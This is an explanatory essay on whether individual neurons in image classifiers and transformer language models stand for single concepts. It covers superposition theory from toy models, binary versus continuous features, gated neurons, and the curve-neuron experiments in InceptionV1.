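# Monosemantic neurons in vision models and language models: what has been shown and what remains open

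## What it means for a neuron to stand for one concept

An artificial neural network consists of many units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers and outputs a single number, its activation. Engineers choose the layout, but training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what each neuron responds to. Nobody decides in advance what a particular neuron is for, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers, have to find out by experiment. Their work would be easiest if neurons were monosemantic, meaning that each responded to a single concept and nothing else. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the color red or a left-facing curve. Researchers could understand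 such a network by examining one neuron at a time.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) wrote that other researchers had convincingly demonstrated monosemantic neurons in image classifiers. They cited *Curve Circuits* (2021), in which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out from a classifier's weights how it detects curves and then rebuilt the mechanism by hand. Gurnee and colleagues knew of no work that rigorously showed monosemanticity in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They noted that, in experiments on very small networks, the most important features get their own neurons when features vary by degree and differ greatly in importance, which is how much the network's error falls when it represents a feature. They called it "less clear" whether this also happens for important binary features, which are either present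 or absent.

That was in 2023. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Whether this estimate overturns the earlier conclusion depends largely on what "neuron", "job" and "one" mean.

### Neurons in image classifiers and in transformers

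A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinearity, a fixed function that bends or cuts off part of the range. *Neuron Interpretation*, a teaching page from Bau Lab, gives an example with the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. For a neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, the sum is about 0.67. For another neuron in the same layer, with large negative weights, it is about −3.0. The nonlinearity is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the two activations are about 0.67 and 0.

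In a convolutional network, a common design for image classifiers, a layer applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image. "Neuron" then means a whole channel, which is one set of weights and the grid of activations it produces. A curve neuron responds to its curve anywhere in the image.

A transformer works on text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds something to it. Attention layers move information from one token to another. The multilayer perceptron blocks, or MLP blocks, process each token separately, and they hold about two thirds of the parameters in the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied. The neurons of a transformer are the hidden units of these blocks. Write x for the residual stream at one token, after a rescaling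 step. The activation of a neuron is

a = σ(u · x + b)

where u is the neuron's list of input weights, b is a constant and σ is the nonlinearity. The neuron then adds a · v to the residual stream, where v is its list of output weights, and the block's total contribution is the sum of these terms over all its neurons, plus a constant.

The input weights u and the constant b determine when the neuron fires. The output weights v determine what effect the firing has, and they stay the same for every text; only the amount a changes. We can therefore examine a neuron's meaning through what makes it fire or through what its firing does. The definition of "monosemantic" in the 2023 verdict covers only what makes it fire.

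### Why single neurons are natural candidates

A concept may not line up with a single neuron. Ten thousand neurons span a space of ten thousand dimensions, and a network could in principle use any direction in that space to represent "text in French". The nonlinearity is the reason to look first at the directions of single neurons.

Without a nonlinearity, an MLP block would have activations Ux and output VUx, where the matrices U and V contain the input and output weights of all the neurons. For any rotation R, replacing U with RU and V with VR⁻¹ would turn the neurons into mixtures of the old ones. The output would stay the same for every input, because VR⁻¹RUx = VUx. The network's behavior therefore gives no reason to treat its individual neurons as more meaningful than mixtures of them.

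The trick fails when a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For the sums (1, −1), a rotation by 45 degrees followed by ReLU gives (1.41, 0), whereas ReLU followed by the same rotation gives (0.71, 0.71). The axes now matter, so researchers say the layer has a privileged basis. Training can also favor these axes, because each neuron applies its nonlinearity to one sum. Two features that share a neuron therefore interfere with each other, while features on separate neurons can vary independently. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity of its own, which is why Gurnee and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for the values just after one. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the same way.

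All this makes concepts more likely to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Gurnee and colleagues used 21 compound words, such as "social security", to test whether alignment occurs. They took the 50 single neurons that best distinguished a compound from its two words in other pairings, and compared them with the 50 best directions after multiplying the activations by a random matrix. The neurons did better, so the neuron axes are special in these models, at least for this task. But being more informative than a random direction is a much weaker property than standing for one concept, and the neurons that recognized compounds also fired on a great many unrelated phrases.

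### Positive and negative activations

A neuron with ReLU outputs either zero or a positive value. Newer models mostly use smoother functions such as GELU and Swish (also called SiLU), which resemble ReLU but can output slightly negative values, down to about −0.28 for Swish. Even these small negative values can matter. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) compared two models and found that one class of neurons had its distinctive structure on the positive side in OPT 1.3B, which uses ReLU, and on the negative side in Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU.

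Gated units go much further. Many current models, among them OLMo and Llama, use a design called SwiGLU, for which Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, give the formula neuron by neuron. Each neuron has two lists of input weights, g for the gate and u for the input proper, and its activation is

a = Swish(g · x) × (u · x)

The second factor can have either sign and any size, so when the gate is open the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A positive activation adds v to the residual stream and a negative one adds −v, which pushes the model's prediction the opposite way. The two signs can respond to different inputs and have different effects, so researchers have begun to treat them as separate units, called poles. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a neuron pole as each sign of a neuron's activation. This choice affects the count,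 because a neuron that does one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative is polysemantic as a neuron but adds two single-job poles to a figure like the 90% above.

Separating a neuron's positive activations from its negative ones may not be enough. The gate and the input can each be positive or negative, and two of the four combinations yield a positive activation. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights correspond closely to the word "again". In 67.7% of cases its gate was positive and its input negative, and the strongest of those activations came mostly before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The strongest activations fit the output weights only when both gate and input were negative, which happened about 17% of the time. In those activations, "again" was often the correct next word, or at least a plausible one, as it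 is after "once". The product of two negatives is positive, so the neuron made "again" more likely. A tool that kept only the largest positive activations would have missed this pattern, because the largest ones occurred when both gate and input were positive, where Gerstner and Schütze saw no pattern.

### One concept, related concepts, unrelated concepts

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Gurnee and colleagues add that most humans should be able to recognize it, but they concede that the field has no settled definition of a feature. They strictly define a monosemantic neuron as one that activates if and only if a certain feature is present. A polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated features. Cammarata recalls the best-known example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

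A faceted neuron falls between a monosemantic and a polysemantic one, activating for several different things with a shared meaning. A neuron for knives, forks and spoons is faceted, since all three are cutlery, while a neuron for dice and poetry is polysemantic. The distinction matters because a standard way to look for polysemanticity is to collect the texts that activate a neuron and sort them into clusters. A single cluster is evidence for one concept, but a neuron with several clusters could be either faceted or polysemantic. Someone has to judge whether the clusters belong together, and Gurnee and colleagues admit that this judgment is subjective.

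It is sometimes hard to decide whether a neuron stands for one concept. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step naturally extends the previous one, but someone who saw only the first and the last would probably call them unrelated. Weak activations raise a similar problem. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds, less strongly, to MAGA hats and to people around him, so the number of things it "activates for" depends on how strong a response must be to count.

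Whether a neuron seems to stand for one concept can also depend on whether one looks at its inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by the topics it detects, but in both cases it adds the name "John" to the model's prediction. Tigges and colleagues conclude from such difficulties that a neuron's label can depend on what one counts as a single concept, and they prefer to describe neurons by the computations they take part in. That is a reasonable research strategy, but it answers a somewhat different question from the one in the 2023 verdict.

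### Superposition and distributed representations

Polysemanticity is often confused with superposition and distributed representation. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, and the overlap causes errors known as interference. A distributed representation means that a combination of neurons represents a feature, so the feature's direction differs from that of any single neuron. Polysemanticity can be established by studying one neuron, and a distributed representation by studying one feature. Superposition is a property of the whole layer, so showing it conclusively requires finding more features than neurons.

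Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, because the layer represents more features than it has neurons, but a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. A layer with two neurons might represent two features, "cat" and "car". A cat sets both neurons to 1, and a car sets only the first to 1, so the first neuron is polysemantic. A later layer can still recover both features without error, because the second neuron gives "cat" and the first minus the second gives "car". This works even when both are in the picture and the activations are 2 and 1. The two features fit into two dimensions, and the first neuron responds to both only because the "cat" direction is not aligned with a single neuron.

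A feature can also be distributed across neurons without being in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player. A model might well have one neuron for people who are alive, one for women and one for soccer. The three neurons together easily identify the combined feature, though none does so alone, and each can be monosemantic. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this composition and distinguishes it from superposition, which the older term "distributed representation" conflated with it.

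Superposition can also occur when no feature is distributed across neurons in the ordinary sense. In another example from Gurnee and colleagues, each of 100 neurons represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. That makes 200 features in 100 dimensions, with each feature on a single neuron. The model can distinguish a neuron's two features because other parts of the residual stream already encode whether the text is code or romance.

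These distinctions affect how much we can infer from a polysemantic neuron. For several years, many researchers took such neurons as a sign of superposition, and superposition as a reason to stop using neurons as units of analysis. Where superposition occurs, if it occurs, is disputed. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that typical transformers compress features through superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons.

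The main alternative to analyzing individual neurons is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If superposition has mixed concepts together in the neurons, these features should be easier to interpret than the neurons.

### Four claims in one

Earlier work by the same team on the neurons studied in *Curve Circuits* split the claim that a neuron detects curves into four claims. Causality is the claim that the neuron responds to curves themselves and not to something that tends to accompany them, such as clocks. Generality is the claim that it responds to curves whatever their color, brightness or texture and across a wide range of radii. Purity is the claim that the neuron has no meaningful second function. Family is the claim that the curve neurons together cover every orientation.

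Generality and purity together roughly mean that a neuron fires if and only if a curve is present. A neuron that misses many curves lacks generality, and one that also fires for something else lacks purity. Researchers can support causality, generality and family with examples, for instance by drawing curves and measuring the response. Purity is harder to support because it requires evidence that the neuron has no other function. The team tested it in several ways and concluded only that any second function of its curve neurons would have to be rare.

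The difficulty is worse for text. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fires on French. They believed that it and others like it were monosemantic, but they called this extremely difficult to prove. A proof would first require a definition of what counts as French. The neuron also fires on French names in English sentences, which could mean either that the neuron isn't monosemantic or that the definition is wrong. A proof would also require searching billions of tokens for exceptions, and random samples are poorly suited to finding rare ones. If a second trigger turns up once in ten million tokens, a random sample of one million will miss it about nine times out of ten.

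## Theory: when a concept gets its own neuron, and why yes-or-no concepts may not

A search through text can miss a neuron's rare second trigger, so it helps to know whether theory gives any reason to expect one. Most of the theory comes from toy models, which are tiny networks trained on invented data. The experimenter chooses the features, so can see exactly where each one ends up in the network. Gurnee and colleagues relied on a toy model when they wrote that the most important continuous features get their own neurons. In that model, the result holds only under certain conditions.

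### Storing many features in few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues began with a network whose only task is to squeeze a list of features through a narrow layer and then restore it. The input x has n entries, one for each feature. An entry is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so these features come in degrees. The hidden layer has m dimensions, fewer than n, and the network computes

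h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that stands for feature i in the hidden layer. To read the feature back, the network measures how far h points in that direction, adds a constant bᵢ and applies ReLU. Training minimizes the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. If one feature has ten times the importance of another, the same mistake costs ten times as much.

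Without the final ReLU, the network gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and ignores the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, the network stores more features as they become sparser. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

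The reason is visible in the loss when only one feature is present, at full strength. Adding up the cases for all features gives

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is interference, the false reading of feature j that feature i causes. ReLU turns a negative false reading into zero, so directions that point away from each other add no interference, and a slightly negative b also cancels small positive overlaps. Interference causes errors mainly when several features are present at once, which is rare when sparsity is high.

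Whether an important feature gets its own dimension depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely features are active. In a network with 20 features and five dimensions, where each feature had 0.7 times the importance of the one before, the less important features began sharing dimensions first, while the most important did not share. At high sparsity, every feature shared, including the most important. In their summary, Gurnee and colleagues mention differences in importance but not this dependence on sparsity, which matters because many features of text are very rare.

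### From dimensions to neurons

The hidden layer in this model has no nonlinearity, so rotating it doesn't change the model's output, and a feature with its own dimension may not align with a single neuron. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer and studied networks with ten features and five neurons. They trained 1,000 networks for each setting and kept the one with the lowest loss.

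| Chance that a feature is present | Neurons with one feature | The other neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% or more | 5 | none |
| about 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 neurons hold 3 features |
| 15% | 2 | 3 neurons hold 5 features |
| 12% | 1 | 4 neurons hold 6 features |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 neurons hold 8 features |
| 4% or less | 0 | each feature is a pair of neurons |

Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so in the last row each feature has its own pair. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in these networks, which is that the task doesn't need a nonlinearity in the hidden layer and training bypasses it whenever possible.

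The next task did require a nonlinearity, because the network had to output the absolute value of each feature, with values now ranging from −1 to 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute this for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the network's 40 neurons could handle 20 features without sharing. The data had 100 features, each with 0.8 times the importance of the one before. When features were present at least 30% of the time, every neuron served a single feature. At 3%, a few neurons were highly polysemantic, and these represented features of low importance. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

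In between, some neurons were monosemantic and others polysemantic, and the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic. This result is the best theoretical reason to expect dedicated neurons in a real network. Many neurons in this range also had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Their strongest activations would come almost entirely from the main feature, and the other features would show up only among weaker activations.

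### How much of a dimension a feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated the room in a layer as a budget. They defined the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension dedicated to it. It equals 1 if no other direction overlaps with Wᵢ, ½ for each member of an antipodal pair, and 0 for a feature that the network ignores. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions.

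When the loss is as low as possible, moving a little capacity from one shared feature to another cannot reduce it further, so a small increase in capacity must lower the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares. A feature gets a full dimension if more capacity would still lower the loss by more than this common amount, and no capacity if even the first small increase would lower it by less. Sharing requires diminishing returns, because if each increase lowered the loss more than the last, the best solution would give some features a full dimension and others nothing.

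Scherlis and colleagues solved one case exactly. Their network has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer squaring neurons than features. The weight vᵢ plays the part of importance. The answer also depends on the kurtosis k, the average fourth power of a feature's value once its mean is 0 and its variance 1. Features that are usually zero and occasionally large have high kurtosis. For k above 3, the outcome for feature i is

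- a full dimension if vᵢ > λ
- part of a dimension if 2λ/(k − 1) < vᵢ < λ
- nothing if vᵢ < 2λ/(k − 1)

where λ is a cut-off that depends on how many features compete for how many neurons. For k of 3 or less, no feature shares. A feature that is present with probability p, and then spread evenly around zero, has a kurtosis of 1.8/p. At p = 0.01 this is 180, so features share over a wide range of importance, from λ down to about one ninetieth of λ.

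In this model, with six features and three neurons, a feature at least 2.5 times as important as the others always gets a full dimension, however sparse the data. But Scherlis and colleagues also ran the storage model of Elhage and colleagues with six features in three dimensions, and there a feature could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. So whether an important feature gets its own dimension depends on the task the toy network performs.

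In this model, a feature with a capacity of 1 has a dimension to itself, but that dimension need not line up with a neuron. This is because the network's output is a sum of squares, which stays the same when the hidden layer is rotated.

### Sharing by accident

In the accounts so far, features share neurons because the network has fewer neurons than features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another cause, called incidental polysemanticity. Lecomte and colleagues studied toy networks with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have had its own neuron. Because the initial weights are random, several features may by chance start closest to the same neuron. Training then strengthens their connections to it, and noise or a penalty that favors sparse activations can keep the features on that neuron.

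Features can end up sharing a neuron by chance alone. If 100 features were each assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons would stay empty. Real training doesn't assign features at random, but the calculation shows that having more neurons than features doesn't guarantee each feature its own neuron.

Sparsity penalties may not be a reliable way to train polysemanticity away. Elhage and colleagues found that penalizing hidden activations easily removed superposition from their toy models, but increased the loss. In the setup Lecomte and colleagues studied, a penalty of the same general type helps preserve neuron sharing that arose by accident. Because sharing can arise this way, a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence that a layer has too few neurons to give each concept its own.

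### Two kinds of interference

The features in the storage model vary in degree. To explain how yes-or-no features differ, Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two ways that features A and B can interfere. In alternating interference, only one is present, and the network has to identify which one. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the network has to detect both without mistaking the result for a stronger A.

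Suppose A and B are binary, and their directions have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3. The network reads A by measuring the activation along A's direction. The table shows this reading, r, and the output of a ReLU that subtracts 0.3 and rescales the result, ReLU(r − 0.3)/0.7.

| Present | Reading along A | After the ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0 |
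| both | 1.3 | 1.43 |

A threshold at 0.65 gives the right answer in all four cases. A single ReLU handles alternating interference perfectly, but it overstates A by 43% when both features are present. Correcting this takes two ReLUs, since ReLU(r − 0.3) − ReLU(r − 1) equals 0.7 whether r is 1 or 1.3. This fits the observation by Gurnee and colleagues that simultaneous interference is harder for the usual nonlinearities to handle.

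If A comes in degrees, a reading of 0.3 could mean that A is present at strength 0.3, or that A is absent and B is fully present. The ReLU from the table outputs 0 in both cases, so it removes the false alarm but also erases every value of A up to 0.3. It also turns a true value of 0.5 into 0.29. The same subtraction does no harm to a binary feature, which never takes values between 0 and 1.

With only two features in two dimensions, the network could recover A exactly by also reading along B and computing (r_A − 0.3 r_B)/0.91. When there are more features than dimensions, no linear correction can recover them all exactly at once, and the ambiguity becomes a real problem.

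How often each kind of interference arises depends on how common the features are. If A and B occur independently, each with probability 0.01, exactly one is present 1.98% of the time and both are present 0.01% of the time, so alternating cases are 198 times as frequent. With probabilities of 0.5, they would be only twice as frequent.

When each feature is active with a small probability p, the frequency of alternating interference (only one of two features is active) is proportional to p, and that of simultaneous interference (both are active) is proportional to p². The benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to p. As features become rarer, the benefit and the alternating interference therefore shrink at the same rate, while simultaneous interference shrinks much faster. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that whether features share neurons depends mainly on simultaneous interference.

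### Why importance counts for less when a feature is binary

Both kinds of interference can therefore be minor for rare binary features. A threshold can filter out alternating interference, and simultaneous interference is uncommon because the features are seldom active at the same time. Simultaneous interference is also uncommon for rare continuous features, but alternating interference still blurs their values.

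This weakens the link between importance and dedicated neurons for binary features, though an important binary feature may still get its own neuron. Importance multiplies the penalty for an error. If B regularly distorts the reading of a continuous A, making A more important raises the penalty until a separate neuron is worth having. If A is binary and a threshold already removes the error, making A more important adds little penalty.

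The tolerance has limits, because false readings add up. Suppose that 20 features each overlap with A by 0.3, and that A and these features all occur independently with probability 0.01. Any three of the 20 together produce a reading of 0.9, which exceeds the threshold of 0.65 even when A is absent. At least three are present about 0.1% of the time, so there is roughly one false alarm for every ten real occurrences of A. That error rate could justify giving an important feature its own neuron.

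The experimental evidence for a difference between binary and continuous features is thin. Gurnee and colleagues note that the storage model rarely fit more than five continuous features into two dimensions, and those had considerable interference. In toy experiments on memorization, Henighan and colleagues found that networks could fit many more binary features into two dimensions with little loss. But only one of those features was ever present at a time, so they couldn't interfere by being active together, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the features being binary.

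In one case, being binary gives no advantage. Shi and colleagues analyze two binary features stored in one dimension as an antipodal pair, so that h = A − B. The network reads A as ReLU(h) and B as ReLU(−h). Both readings are exact unless A and B are present together, when h is 0 and the network misses both. If each feature is present with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p², compared with p if the network stores A perfectly and ignores B. At p = 0.01, sharing the dimension reduces the error by a factor of 50.

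If errors on A in this example count I times as much as errors on B, sharing gives a weighted error of (I + 1)p² and ignoring B gives p. Sharing is better as long as I is below 1/p − 1, which is 99 at p = 0.01. For continuous features with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same calculation puts the limit at about 199. In an antipodal pair, sharing is therefore better over a wider range of importance for continuous features than for binary ones, because the ReLU sets negative false readings to zero.

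The formula of Scherlis and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A binary feature that is active with probability 0.01 has a kurtosis of about 98, compared with 180 for the continuous feature described earlier, so it shares neurons with other features over a narrower range of importance.

The argument that binary features share more easily therefore depends on positive overlaps. These are unavoidable once a layer holds more than two features per dimension. For example, five features in two dimensions can form a regular pentagon, where neighboring directions overlap by 0.31. Positive overlaps are also normal for ReLU neurons, which never output negative values, so two features that activate the same neuron must overlap positively in that layer. The argument should hold for ReLU neurons, and approximately for GELU neurons. It is weaker for gated neurons, which could hold an antipodal pair,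 with one feature as positive outputs and the other as negative outputs.

### Sharing with something that never appears alongside

Two features that never occur together can't interfere by being active at the same time, so they are natural candidates for sharing a dimension. In small experiments with two hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that networks placed mutually exclusive features in opposite directions and features that always occurred together at right angles.

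The neuron that Gurnee and colleagues imagine for a feature of Python code and a feature of romance novels is of this type. Suppose that the neuron outputs n = 1 for either feature, and that the residual stream already contains a value c, which is 1 in code and 0 elsewhere. A later neuron can compute

ReLU(n + c − 1)

This is 1 only if the shared neuron is active and the text is code, so it recovers the Python feature exactly. A second neuron that uses the value for novels instead recovers the other feature. The shared neuron is still polysemantic by any definition, but the network as a whole always separates its two meanings.

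Gurnee and colleagues suggested that even a very important feature may not get a neuron to itself. Many rare features probably never occur alongside it, and the network may store it together with some of them. A neuron for Python code might then also respond to something that appears once in ten million tokens of ordinary prose.

Rarity alone doesn't make this arrangement worthwhile, though. If the partner appears once in ten million tokens, the false signal for Python is equally rare, but so is the benefit of representing the partner. Whether sharing helps therefore depends on how much each error matters, and a false "Python" could well matter more than a missed rare phrase. Sharing is worthwhile if the network can easily tell the two apart, as it can when it already represents the context. It could also persist by accident, because training has few chances to correct an error that occurs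 once in ten million tokens.

### Yes-or-no concepts that the network treats as a matter of degree

Gurnee and colleagues also give a reason to expect some binary features to get their own neurons. Whether a text is in French is usually a yes-or-no question, but a network that reads from left to right may have to combine many small clues, such as an accent, a common ending or a word that French shares with English. Partway through, the useful quantity is closer to a probability. A value of 0.3 would then mean "possibly French", so the network could not discard it as interference from another feature.

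Gurnee and colleagues expected superposition to suit compound words particularly well, and features like French much less. A neuron can detect "social security" from just the current word and the one before it, and there is a wide gap between its activation on the phrase and on everything else. The phrase also can't occupy the same position as "prime factors" or any other compound, so they don't interfere with each other by occurring at the same time.

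On this account, whether a concept gets its own neuron depends on how cleanly the network can separate present from absent when it computes the feature. A concept that is yes-or-no in the world can still be graded inside the network. This favors dedicated neurons for broad properties of a text. Those properties are often important as well, so in a trained model it would be hard to tell whether one got its own neuron because it is graded or because it is important.

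The argument is plausible but not decisive. In the same paper, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that MLP neurons may turn accumulated evidence into a nearly yes-or-no signal, with "is Python code" as their example. In later layers, the feature could then share neurons with other features again. The pressure for a dedicated neuron would be strongest in layers where the evidence is still graded, but nobody has worked out in theory how many layers those are.

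### Computing with shared neurons

The storage model concerns features that already exist, whereas a transformer's MLP neurons compute new ones. A feature that is easy to store in superposition might be hard to compute in superposition.

Shi and colleagues review recent mathematical work on this difference, much of which concerns binary features. In a typical task, a network receives a list of yes-or-no inputs and must compute many ANDs, each true if two particular inputs are both true. As long as few features are present at once, a layer can store the results in a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of results. Adler and Shavit studied how many neurons it takes to compute them, considering networks of fixed depth and precision whose parameters can be set to compute any ordered list of such ANDs. They proved that m neurons per layer can handle at most on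 the order of m²/log m outputs and gave a construction that comes close to this limit. Computing the results thus takes a much wider layer than storing them, but for large m the limit still allows far more than one feature per neuron.

A construction by Hänni and colleagues shows how each neuron can help compute many ANDs, with no neuron dedicated to any one of them. Each neuron receives a random selection of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of its inputs are true. A later layer computes whether both inputs in a particular pair are true by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Other pairs activate some of these neurons too, but few inputs are true at once, so most of the errors average out.

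Such proofs show that sharing is possible for binary features, not that training leads to it. The construction can also require an enormous width. One bound on it grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, which is about 25 billion for a million inputs, before constants. Hänni and colleagues also showed that suitable random networks already contain readable ANDs, so finding one in a trained network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it.

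Experiments with trained networks have given mixed results. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse continuous features. The trained network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the others, which they took as evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the network's design had mixed the features slightly into one another's targets. When they removed this mixing, the advantage disappeared.

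Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the clean task and changed the loss instead. With squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 through a shared code, in which each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. To test this code, they moved the activation pattern of one feature onto the neurons of another, and the network's strongest output switched to the other feature every time. Sharing neurons weakened the outputs to about 81% of the correct slope.

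The probable reason is that higher powers penalize large errors more heavily, and a dropped feature causes a large error whenever it occurs. The neurons appeared dedicated with an exponent of two and were polysemantic with an exponent of four, although the data, the number of neurons and the importance of the features were the same. Language models learn by predicting the next token, with a loss that differs from both of these. We therefore can't tell from these experiments which outcome to expect in a language model, but they show that importance and sparsity are not enough to predict it.

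### How far the toy results carry over

Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which of their findings would generalize from their models to real networks. They expected real networks to contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, but were much less confident about the geometric patterns. As support, they noted that polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers of InceptionV1, a well-known image classifier. Later layers detect more specific features, which occur more rarely, and under the theory rarer features should share neurons more. They also pointed to the very polysemantic neurons in the first MLP layer of language models. These observations fit the theory, but researchers knew of them before the model existed, so they are a weaker test than a new prediction would have been.

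A direct test is difficult because it requires knowing the model's features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that superposition can be measured exactly in a toy model with 100 features and 20 hidden units, but not in a real model, whose true features are unknown. The importance and sparsity of a real model's features are also unknown. Without estimates of both, nobody can say which row of the table for the ten-feature network a language model resembles, if any.

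GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about five million neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues think it likely that the model can recognize the names of more people than that. Recognizing a name made up of several tokens requires a nonlinearity, so they concluded that names must share neurons. If their estimate is right, most names can't have a neuron each. French or Python code could still have its own neuron, since a network could dedicate a few thousand neurons to its most important features and represent everything else with the remaining millions.

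## Controlled experiments on curve neurons in an image classifier

The best-documented candidates for monosemantic neurons are ten neurons that respond to curves. They are in the fifth layer, known as 3b, of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. Each neuron responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation.

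A first study in 2020 measured what curve neurons respond to. *Curve Circuits* followed in January 2021 and traced how the network's weights produce those responses. The researchers had expected to understand these neurons within a week but spent months on them. Many of the detailed measurements concern a single neuron, number 379 in layer 3b (3b:379), because some of the experiments took a lot of manual work.

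The team chose curves partly because researchers disagreed about whether neurons track meaningful properties of images. Most accepted that the first layer contains edge detectors, but many doubted the reports of neurons for ears or faces. Curves fall between these two kinds of feature. They are also easy to draw, and layer 3b is close enough to the input for a researcher to follow the weights back to the pixels.

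In theory, curves are also good candidates for dedicated neurons because they are common, come in degrees and matter to many later neurons. Even a perfect result for curves would thus be weak evidence about rare concepts that are either present or absent.

### Images made to excite a neuron

The team's first method was feature visualization, which creates an image instead of searching for one. The procedure starts from noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and adjusts the pixels to increase it. After many repetitions, the image activates the neuron very strongly. For the curve neurons, the final image always showed a curve.

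Feature visualization supports the causal claim that the neurons respond to curves themselves. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah explained that the method separates correlation from causation because the finished image contains only what made the neuron fire.

The method also gives some evidence for purity, the claim that the neuron has no meaningful second function. The team added a term to the optimization that rewarded variety among the images, and still got only curves. The same method had shown that one InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts, so it can reveal a second trigger about as strong as the first. It could easily miss a weaker one, because the optimization always moves toward stronger activations.

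Unexpectedly, the images showed small lines sticking out at right angles from both sides of the curve, an effect the team called combing. Perhaps many curves in photographs have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face, or combing could be a side effect of how earlier layers detect lines. The team didn't settle on an explanation. Combing means that a curve neuron responds slightly to something that isn't strictly part of a curve, though few people would call that a second function.

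### Responses to ordinary photographs

Optimized images look very different from the photographs the network normally processes, so the team also measured 3b:379 on ImageNet. The neuron's average value before the ReLU was about −200, and only about 11% of values were positive. Positive values became exponentially less frequent as they grew, so strong activations were very rare.

The team then sampled images at random from every part of this range. The strongest activations came from curves that resembled the optimized images. Weak activations came from imperfect curves, such as those that were too flat or slightly off the preferred orientation. Most images with activations around zero had straight lines or no arcs, and some had curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative activations came from curves that were even further off. Sampling the whole range matters for purity because a list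 of top-activating examples would miss a second function that appeared only among the weak activations.

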